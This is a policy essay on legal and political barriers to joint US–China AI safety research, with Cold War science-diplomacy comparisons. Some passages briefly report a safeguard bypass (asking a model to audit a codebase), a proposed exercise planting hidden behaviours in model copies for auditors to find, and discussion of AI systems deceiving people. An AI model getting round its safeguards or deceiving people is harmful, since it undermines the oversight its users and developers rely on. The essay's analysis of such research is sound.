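Countries would not need experiments to agree on a definition of an AI incident, and Bucknall and colleagues think a shared definition could help them build compatible monitoring systems. Public incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep quiet.

Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare without a common definition. Suppose the United States and China each record 100 events in a year: 20 in which an AI system harmed someone, 30 near misses and 50 attempts by hackers to break into AI systems. If an American office counts only the events that caused harm, it will report 20 incidents. If a Chinese office counts every *anquan* problem, a term that covers both safety and security, it will report 100. China's systems will then look five times as dangerous, even though both countries had the same number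 of each kind of event.

The governments could avoid much of this by recording a few facts about each event separately:

- whether it caused harm or only could have
- whether the system did something nobody had told it to do
- whether a person caused the event deliberately
- whether it affected another country.

Each government could still use its own word for the result. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already distinguishes an AI incident, which leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to it. The United States belongs to the OECD but China doesn't, and Beijing may not want to adopt definitions it had no part in writing. Cai Cuihong raised a similar objection to review procedures that Washington defined alone.

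SC 42 could give China an equal say in the definitions, but judging by how long TS 6254 took, agreeing on them could take years. The two governments need working definitions for their incident channel much sooner. Their officials could agree on a short provisional list and let the committee improve it later.

A shared definition of an incident is probably the most attainable standard that the two governments have not yet completed. It is easier to agree on than a measure of explainability, because officials can choose what counts as an incident, whereas a measure has to work. Politics could still slow them down, since a broad definition would oblige each government to admit to more failures. Both may therefore prefer a narrow one that excludes the near misses from which researchers could learn most.

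## Legal and political barriers, and the contacts that remain

Suppose an American university and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, want to run the hospital project on a Qwen model. They plan to exchange methods for finding features, hide unwanted behaviors in copies of the model for each other to find, and have a BAAI scientist spend six months in the American laboratory. They would soon need legal advice. American export law restricts what the university may hand over, though it doesn't ban such a project as a whole. BAAI is one of the hardest partners the university could have chosen under these rules.

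### A partner on the Entity List

BAAI has been on the Entity List since 25 March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave its reasons in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). It said BAAI and another Beijing company had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The notice gives no details of the models or chips. BAAI criticised the decision and asked the bureau to reverse it, calling AI a shared resource "akin to electricity", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025).

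An American who wants to send something to an ordinary Chinese university first checks whether it is on a list of controlled goods and technology, which leaves out most everyday software. Sending BAAI anything that falls under the export regulations, even an office laptop, requires a licence, and the bureau presumes it will refuse.

Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. A single department could therefore keep BAAI on the list even if the official AI dialogue went well, unless the White House overruled that department.

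Some of the Chinese organisations most involved in safety work are on the list. BAAI researchers helped launch China's main AI safety network about six weeks before BAAI was listed. Zhipu AI signed the companies' safety pledges at Seoul in May 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed it the following January. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) reports that the bureau accused the companies listed in that round of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. These listings leave American safety researchers with fewer partners, though an organisation's safety research doesn't show that listing it was a mistake, since it may also do military work.

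### What the two teams may share

The export regulations do not cover most of what academics exchange. An exemption dating from the Cold War excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Under the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, researchers may also send a manuscript before publication to foreign co-authors, to others doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of an open conference, provided they intend to publish it.

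The university could therefore write a paper with BAAI, send it drafts and publish the code. Both teams could still download Qwen.

The exemption covers the results of the research, but not controlled technology that researchers bring in to do it. If a chip company lent the Americans a confidential program for running the model faster, they couldn't pass it on to BAAI, even if the project planned to publish every result.

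A harder problem is that safety researchers may want to keep some results secret, and a result they decide to withhold can lose the exemption. Suppose the partners agreed not to publish the internal patterns behind a model's refusals to help with weapons. If the Americans then found such a pattern, they could publish something dangerous, hide it from their partner, or apply for a licence that the bureau would probably refuse. Agreeing not to look for those patterns would therefore be safer than agreeing not to publish them.

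The test with hidden habits raises a smaller version of the problem, because the American team would keep the habits of its 20 altered models secret for two weeks before publishing everything. The exemption probably covers this, since it depends on an intention to publish, but a cautious university lawyer would want the publication plan in writing before anyone sent a file to Beijing.

### When a conversation is an export

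The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Officials call this a "deemed export", and the law treats it as an export to that person's country. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily read.

Permanent residents are exempt from the deemed export rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. A university might therefore be free to show a controlled program to a Chinese scientist with permanent residence but need a licence to show it to a Chinese scientist visiting from BAAI.

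The visiting BAAI scientist could join any meeting about the Qwen project that dealt only with publishable work, but other work in the building would pose a risk. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its staff, lists visiting researchers and other organisations' proprietary technology among the common situations to check. If another group had confidential code from a company, someone would have to make sure the visitor never saw it. Universities know how to do this, but it takes staff time and makes the visitor less useful, because people learn much about how a laboratory works from casual conversations about other projects.

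### Losing access to American models

The teams could build the project only around open-weight models and still use a closed model as a tool, for instance to label the features they found. In June 2026, they could have lost access to that closed model within an afternoon.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, so American researchers lost access too.

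The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published evidence that would show whether the company's account is accurate.

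National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had focused on chips and the tools for making them. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. It adds that lawyers questioned whether export controls can regulate access to a model. Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

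The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it matters for anyone planning joint research. The order treated a Canadian doctoral student like an employee of a Chinese military supplier. It came in a private letter to one company, so a university could not have looked it up beforehand.

The written rules on models have meanwhile loosened. A regulation from the last days of the Biden administration would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it, and the bureau formally removed that control in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). American companies are still not much freer, because they would need a licence to send unpublished weights to BAAI, and the June letter showed that the government can restrict a model without a published rule.

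The companies have their own reasons to keep Chinese researchers out, chiefly the fear of distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Beijing rejects such accusations, but they make it harder for an honest Chinese team to test a closed American model. A company that wanted the research done could get round this by giving the team a named research account and approving its questions in advance.

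### Chips in other countries

The bureau's newest rule, released on 16 November 2026, is less of a threat to the project than it appears. Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips have been renting them in data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries. This measure of computing power accounts for both a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

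At that rate, each chip counts for about 16,000 units. A server with eight chips would be enough for a small Qwen model and would use about 128,000 units, or about 1% of the limit. Training a frontier model from scratch could easily exceed the limit, but interpretability research on an existing model needs far less.

The rule could still affect the project indirectly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre later changes who uses them. An operator in Malaysia who rents many chips to Chinese companies might turn away a small research team to avoid the paperwork.

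Katten also reports, citing the bureau, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Bessent's department was therefore offering China an exchange of testing practices while drafting new limits on its computing power. This might worry a Chinese official deciding whether to let BAAI's staff travel to America.

### Money, and bills in Congress

The university would probably want a federal grant. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires research agencies to exclude members of "malign foreign talent recruitment" programmes, in which a foreign state might pay a scientist to pass on unpublished work. Applicants must also disclose foreign appointments and funding. These rules don't forbid writing a paper with BAAI, but an American professor might decide that one paper isn't worth the risk, since forgetting to list even an unpaid title at a Chinese university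 could lead to an investigation.

Some members of Congress want much tighter limits on research with China. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban joint AI research and development with Chinese organisations. Later that year the House included the SAFE Research Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with institutions tied to China or other rival states, including as co-authors. Congress left it out of the final law in December 2025.

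The SAFE Research Act failed, but it can still discourage research because it would have applied to several years of a scientist's past work. A young researcher who writes a paper with BAAI today can't know whether a future Congress will penalize her for it. The funding rules don't apply to private money, and foundations already pay for much of the unofficial contact between the two countries. But few foundations can replace a university's federal grants.

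### Restrictions on the Chinese side

BAAI would have to clear some of its contributions with Chinese lawyers. China's Data Security Law of 2021 sets conditions on sending "important data" abroad, and another law passed that year protects personal information. The teams avoid most of these restrictions by using fictional patients instead of real referral letters from a Beijing hospital, which would be much harder to share.

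A less obvious obstacle is a set of Chinese rules from 2021 that forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed security flaw in software or network equipment to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Nobody seems to have settled whether the rules cover a language model's tendency to be swayed by an offhand remark. If they do, BAAI could report the problem to Alibaba but could not tell the Americans until it was public.

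China also revised its State Secrets Law in 2024, adding protection for "work secrets", official information that isn't classified but could cause harm if leaked. The category is vague and BAAI works closely with the government, so a manager there could reasonably worry that a list of weaknesses in a leading Chinese model might count as a work secret.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Because this was advice rather than a published ban, researchers couldn't know in advance who would get permission. In AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. She was writing about relations with the United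 States, but Beijing's travel advice has the same effect.

### Which barriers stop the work?

Few of these rules would stop a project that used an open model and published everything. Most would remove only one part of the project, which the partners could often replace.

| Barrier | What it does to the project with BAAI | What the partners could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Stops Americans from sending unpublished tools or any hardware | Use published material or choose an unlisted partner |
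| Deemed-export rule | Stops the visitor from seeing controlled source code | Work in a laboratory that has none, or meet online |
| Suspension of a closed model | Stops all work that depends on it, without notice | Use open-weight models throughout |
| Limit on overseas chips | Nothing directly at this scale | Rent from an operator with few Chinese customers |
| Funding rules and bills | Discourage the American team | Find private money |
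| Chinese data and secrecy rules | Stop some transfers and discourage others | Use invented data and ask for approval early |
| Chinese travel advice | May stop the visit | Meet in a third country such as Singapore |

The legal barriers are highest for the projects that most worry opponents of joint research. A joint study of closed weights, confidential tools or unpublished attack methods would need licences that the American participants would be unlikely to get. This gives opponents some reassurance, but supporters can argue that the law already separates sensitive work from harmless work, so there is less need to discourage the harmless kind.

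Legal uncertainty probably prevents more harmless work than prohibition does, although nobody can count the projects that never began. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reports a survey of scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, taken after several years in which the US government had prosecuted academics over their links with China. Many said fear had led them to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. These scientists often have the language skills and contacts needed to start a joint project.

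Organisations also tend to read the rules more strictly than they have to. In 2019 IEEE, the engineers' association, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals because of the Entity List, then lifted the ban within days after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, published rules that appeared to exclude papers from institutions on a wide range of American lists. After Chinese scientific bodies objected and threatened a boycott, the organisers narrowed the rules and said they had pointed to a government search tool covering far more restrictions than they had to follow.

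The mistake is easy to make because the United States keeps several lists with different effects. The Treasury's main sanctions list forbids Americans nearly all dealings with the people and organisations on it, which can include reviewing and publishing their papers. The Entity List only controls exports, which generally don't include papers submitted to open conferences. Both episodes ended well for the researchers because the conference and the association were large enough for people to notice, whereas nobody threatens a boycott when a university's lawyer advises one professor to stop working with BAAI.

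The bureau could remove much of this uncertainty with a short official statement that studying published models with published methods needs no licence, even with a listed institute, provided the partners publish their results. It did something comparable when it exempted some technology shared for standards work. This would not change the law or reveal any American secrets, though members of Congress who want less contact with China might criticise it.

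### Talks and joint statements

Scientists and former officials kept meeting while the rules tightened. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li argues that research cooperation "intensified" under the second Trump administration, even as the two governments moved apart.

The longest-running example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It began in October 2019 and has held 12 rounds. In August 2024 the two institutions published its most concrete product, a glossary of AI terms used in national security, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. They updated it in January 2026. The glossary would help a Chinese officer reading an American message about an AI incident, though it doesn't make either government adopt the other's definitions.

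The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced the Beijing Statement on red lines, have been held five times since October 2023, most recently in London. In Venice in 2024, participants called for emergency preparedness agreements between countries and independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants discussed the risk that AI systems deceive people. They included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The scientists asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them and urged governments to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify.

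The China Focus essay argues that these scientists also advise their governments, which would give the statements weight. This claim is more convincing for China than for the United States, since the essay also complains that American officials mostly listen to a separate group of security specialists and that no one has carried the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions into NIST's work.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) deals more directly with research. It came out of a conference that the Singaporean government hosted in April 2025, and 88 people from 11 countries signed it. It sorts technical problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It also argues that competitors can gain from sharing some kinds of safety work. An American and a Chinese laboratory could use it to choose a topic without arguing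 over which problems matter, but the signatories did not commit to any joint research.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, is a larger joint work. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to manage them. TIME reported that about 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including China, Britain and the European Union, but that the United States declined to. American scientists still contributed. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Chinese think tank, cited the report when it argued that managing AI's risks had become a global issue, according to AI Safety in China. Both sides can therefore use the same evidence even when one government doesn't endorse the report.

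Most of these contacts involve coordination, which is partly why they have survived. China Focus notes that private foundations such as the Berggruen Institute pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, whereas climate cooperation depended on presidents and shrank when they lost interest. Meetings also need no export licence if nobody brings anything confidential.

### China's safety network

In February 2025, researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Foreigners looking for Chinese counterparts to the American and British testing institutes can start there, but the network is a different sort of body. According to China Focus, the Carnegie Endowment has described it as a "loose coalition", and two of its members are agencies with direct government ties.

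Those ties help Chinese scientists get their findings to officials, but they also leave Western researchers unsure whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent opinion or the government's. The concern is serious for a joint policy statement and much less so for the Qwen project, in which each team tests the other's claims on models whose behaviors the testing team chose.

A formal partnership between the network and CAISI would be awkward because CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, put BAAI on the Entity List. American officials could still discuss published tests with BAAI's staff, but they would have to explain to Congress why they were working with an institute that their own department accuses of helping the Chinese military. A project with a network member that is not on the list would be easier to defend.

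In a more modest contact, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the American organisation that convenes the International Dialogues, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University on 10 March 2026. They compared how the two countries regulate frontier AI and discussed international coordination. A China Focus essay cites the meeting as evidence that cooperation has grown. The meeting shows that Americans could still hold such discussions in Shanghai two months before Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks, but the essay mentions no joint experiment resulting from it.

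### Papers written together

Co-authored papers are better evidence of joint research than meetings are. Stanford's 2023 AI Index found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, and that no other pair of countries had as many. But the number grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate in the period.

A more recent count by WIRED, which covers only NeurIPS, found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 conference had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The number rose slightly, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Joint work at the top of the field has therefore continued at a similar level, but these figures are weak evidence that it has intensified.

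These figures cover AI research of every kind. In the count of safety papers by Bucknall and colleagues, China leads among foreign co-authors. That is encouraging, but a total over several years can't show whether co-authorship is now rising or falling. Counts by institution also ignore where researchers trained, so a paper by a Beijing-trained scientist and her colleagues at an American university counts as purely American.

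Most of these papers come from scientists who know each other, often because one used to study or work with the other. These collaborations can begin without a summit or a consensus statement, so disputes between the governments don't automatically end them. But they depend on students and researchers being able to move between the two countries. If fewer do so now, the number of joint papers might not fall until years later.

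## Scientific agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union

Supporters of joint research often cite the Cold War as proof that rivals can work together. American and Soviet scientists began regular exchange visits in the late 1950s, while arguing over how to detect each other's nuclear tests. In 1975 the two countries docked their spacecraft in orbit, and in 1988 each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Both governments withheld a good deal from each other even when they worked together, and several of the projects ended early for political reasons.

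### The exchange agreement of 1958

On 27 January 1958 the American diplomat William Lacy and the Soviet ambassador, Georgi Zarubin, signed an agreement on exchanges in culture, technology and education. In 1959 the two countries' academies of sciences signed an agreement to exchange scientists, which the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reprints. That November the governments renewed the wider programme for 1960 and 1961. Three days later, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, they signed a memorandum on exchanges in atomic energy.

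The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, counts 124 joint projects in the first year and a half. They ranged from theoretical physics to vaccines, veterinary medicine and Arctic studies, and most had little to do with weapons.

American science was generally ahead, so more knowledge flowed to the Soviet Union than came back. In return, American visitors saw inside institutions that foreigners had almost no other way to study. The scientists also had their own aims. Shields's *Cold War Scientific Diplomacy and Identity* describes them as seeing themselves as both ambassadors and members of an international community.

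Diplomats supervised the exchanges throughout. The programme shrank when relations were bad, but no crisis stopped it before the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

### The Geneva experts and the disputed earthquakes

The two governments disagreed in the 1950s about how to stop nuclear tests. Washington wanted a working system for detecting violations before it signed a ban, and Moscow wanted the ban first. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts couldn't solve a political problem, but he agreed in May.

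The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Its hardest subject was underground explosions, which can be detected at a distance only by their seismic waves, and these are much like those from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every monitoring station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. To use this difference, seismologists need clear records from several stations, and in 1958 they had data from only one underground nuclear test, a small American explosion called Rainier.

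*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the experts settled on a network of control posts. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 to identify 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT). William Penney, who led the British team, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference adopted a plan based on his. It left open whether a suspicious event would automatically lead to an inspection, as the West wanted, or whether each country could veto one.

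Both governments could learn more from such talks than how to police a ban. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which Herbert Scoville wrote for a CIA publication, describes the conference and presents the conference's conclusions as having hidden significance for intelligence.

The agreement began to break down within months. In October 1958 the United States exploded several more devices underground and recorded the waves. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that officials heard the results were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier. The results also suggested that monitoring would be much harder. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, whereas the experts at Geneva had put the number at 20 to 100.

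Soviet and Western scientists met again in November 1959 to discuss the new data. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, which draws on the transcripts, the Soviet delegation treated the 1958 report almost as a treaty and rejected the new data partly because the Americans had used a slightly different seismograph from the agreed one.

The two sides also drew different lines through the same measurements. Seismologists describe the size of a signal by its magnitude, M, on a logarithmic scale. With Y for the explosion's yield in kilotons, the two formulas were

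American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this small gap greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The American estimate was 25,000 a year, and the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

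The gap arose partly because the Soviets excluded readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans kept every reading and accused the Soviets of distorting the statistics. Richards and Zavales consider the Soviet criticism about this zone substantive, unlike the complaint about seismographs.

The angriest argument was about whether setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity would weaken its seismic waves. American physicists had calculated that it could make them up to 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make no difference, or might even strengthen the waves. They also asked why a country that wanted a treaty was paying people to find ways round it. Small explosions in cavities later supported the theory, but the waves were weakened by a factor of less than 300.

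Barth found that every scientist's position on these questions matched his nationality. Hans Bethe wanted a test ban and Albert Latter opposed one, but both Americans defended the cavity theory. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its team to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough for honest people to interpret them to suit their governments.

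By 1981 seismologists had a Nevada formula that gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' figures. The Soviets were much closer to the truth about whether a ban could be monitored. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s the number turned out to be about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor as well as Washington had demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. With the network, they would have done about ten times better.

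The dispute led the United States to fund some of that progress. American support for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. By Barth's account, the Defense Department raised government funding more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The money helped pay for about 125 standard seismograph stations around the world, whose records also supported the new theory of plate tectonics.

In early 1960 both governments agreed in principle to do joint seismic research. But the American plans included small nuclear explosions, and Moscow feared that weapons designers would also use the explosions. The two sides never agreed on safeguards. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the 1958–1961 pause in nuclear testing as a partial success that then failed. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where six countries carried out more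 than 1,500 tests over the next three decades.

### Permissive action links

The United States offered the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, the code locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, without any joint project. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the purchase of these locks for every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so Washington also had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech.

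Accounts differ on how much the Americans shared. Bucknall and colleagues write that the Americans provided basic designs, while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding finds that they passed on only the general concept. The concept would have revealed much less, because a design could help an engineer bypass the lock as well as build one. Even today, little about how the devices work is public.

The American hint about locks on nuclear weapons benefited both countries if it made an unauthorised explosion less likely. Soviet weapons later carried locks, but it is unclear how much the hint influenced their designers. A later crisis could not have disrupted this cooperation, because the Soviets already had the information and the United States had asked for nothing in return.

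### The agreements of 1972 and Apollo–Soyuz

The United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements on science and technology, space, medicine and the environment when President Richard Nixon met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow in May 1972. The two countries had 11 such agreements by 1974.

The best known result was the docking of an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz on 17 July 1975. The two countries' docking gear was incompatible, so the engineers agreed on a new mechanism in which either half could be active or passive, and each country built its own version. Soyuz carried ordinary air at normal pressure, while Apollo carried pure oxygen at about a third of that pressure, so an astronaut who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo could have suffered the bends. The Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz for the flight, and the Americans built an airlock to go between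 the two craft.

The Apollo-Soyuz mission required more openness than Moscow was used to. Soviet engineers told NASA how a faulty valve had killed three cosmonauts in 1971, because the Americans wouldn't risk their crew without knowing. But each side needed only the details of the shared docking system, and could keep its rockets and manufacturing methods secret.

Some Americans complained that the Soviet Union had gained more from the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission, in prestige and in knowledge of how NASA managed a project. In 1977 NASA and the Soviet Academy agreed to study docking the American space shuttle with a Soviet station, but relations worsened and the project did not go ahead. The joint design eventually proved useful to both countries in 1995, when a descendant of the docking mechanism connected the shuttle to the Russian station Mir.

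The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Jimmy Carter cut back official exchanges. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy when the Soviet government sent the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov into internal exile, but individual scientists continued to visit. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan announced that he would not renew the agreements on energy and on science and technology, and the space agreement lapsed in 1982.

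An August 1983 index in the Reagan Library lists the surviving agreements, including those on the environment, public health, agriculture, housing and the artificial heart. Cooperation on these subjects was probably easier to defend to voters than cooperation in space, because few would object to a joint study of heart disease.

### How much American science leaked?

By then many officials in Washington thought the exchanges had been a mistake. They argued that the Soviet Union had needed Western know-how to narrow the gap in military technology, and that its intelligence services were using visiting scholars to collect it. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

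The Corson report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to its armed forces, but that very little of it had come from universities or open scientific communication.

Six members of Corson's panel had access to secret evidence. In the *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) accept a senior intelligence official's estimate that Soviet bloc intelligence services were involved in acquiring about 70% of the militarily useful technology that came from the West. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and published sources, and only a very small percentage came from exchanges of scientists and students.

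Their memorandum also describes how the government screened visitors from communist countries. A committee of several agencies formally reviewed about 7% of the programmes it screened. It judged that about a third of those (roughly 23 in every 1,000 screened) posed significant problems and that perhaps half (35 in every 1,000) raised lesser concerns. The government usually asked for a change of subject or itinerary and let the visit go ahead.

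Some visitors abused their position by straying outside their agreed subject or travelling where they weren't supposed to, and a few took part in plainly illegal work such as intelligence drops. Deutch and colleagues could not trace any significant loss of critical technology to these episodes. They also noted that some intelligence officers found it suspicious to spend long hours in a library, although most American researchers do the same.

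People who cite this finding sometimes leave out its limits. Intelligence agencies had not looked specifically for losses through open science, because they were busy with larger ones. The subpanel compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack and said that past evidence couldn't rule out bigger losses later. The full panel worried most about "know-how", which a visitor picks up by working in a laboratory for months. The panel's evidence therefore supports publishing and short visits more strongly than it supports long joint projects.

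Both countries also benefited from the exchanges. According to the memorandum, American scientists who took part had supplied "significant intelligence reporting" on Soviet military technology. To a suspicious official in Moscow, that statement would have been as good evidence of intelligence gathering as anything in Washington's files on Soviet visitors.

The report recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met all four of these conditions:

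- the technology was developing rapidly and moved quickly from science to use
- it had direct military applications, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques
- the Soviet Union would get a significant military benefit soon
- the United States was the only source, or any friendly country that had the technology controlled it as tightly.

Research that met all four criteria but did not need to be secret fell into a small "gray area". For such research, the panel would have let the government keep certain foreigners off a project and ask for changes to a paper before publication.

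Corson took the findings to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, whose advisers had been warning him about leaks from universities. *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*, a press report from the time, quotes Corson as saying that Weinberger was "torn between his impulses".

Reagan largely settled the matter on 21 September 1985 with the directive NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It applies to federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. These results were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the research, and it had to consider doing so before awarding the grant. The directive was more liberal than Corson's panel because it made no provision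 for a gray area between open and classified research.

A *Physics Today* editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called the directive a milestone in a debate that began in 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more critical and warned of a loophole. The directive allows any restriction provided for by statute, which includes export controls.

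### The dispute over 150 kilotons

President Richard Nixon signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and President Gerald Ford signed a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976. The Senate had approved neither by the mid-1980s, but both countries said they were keeping to the limit. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken it.

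The accusation depended on seismology and geology. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that the Earth's crust and upper mantle differ between the Soviet test sites and Nevada, so explosions of the same yield can produce seismic waves of different sizes. The two formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the main sites show how much this matters:

Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Soviet site in Kazakhstan: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

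A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials knew they had to correct for geology but disagreed about how much. They would falsely accuse the Soviets of cheating if the correction was too small and miss real violations if it was too large.

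In May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* and found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The administration was not satisfied. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, likewise said that distant seismic stations couldn't estimate yields accurately enough to verify the treaty.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

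In May 1986, while the governments argued, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, agreed in Moscow with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side could place seismic stations near the other's main nuclear test site. Within weeks American scientists were recording in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, so at first they had no nuclear explosions to record, but they learned a good deal about how seismic waves travel there from earthquakes and the site's background noise.

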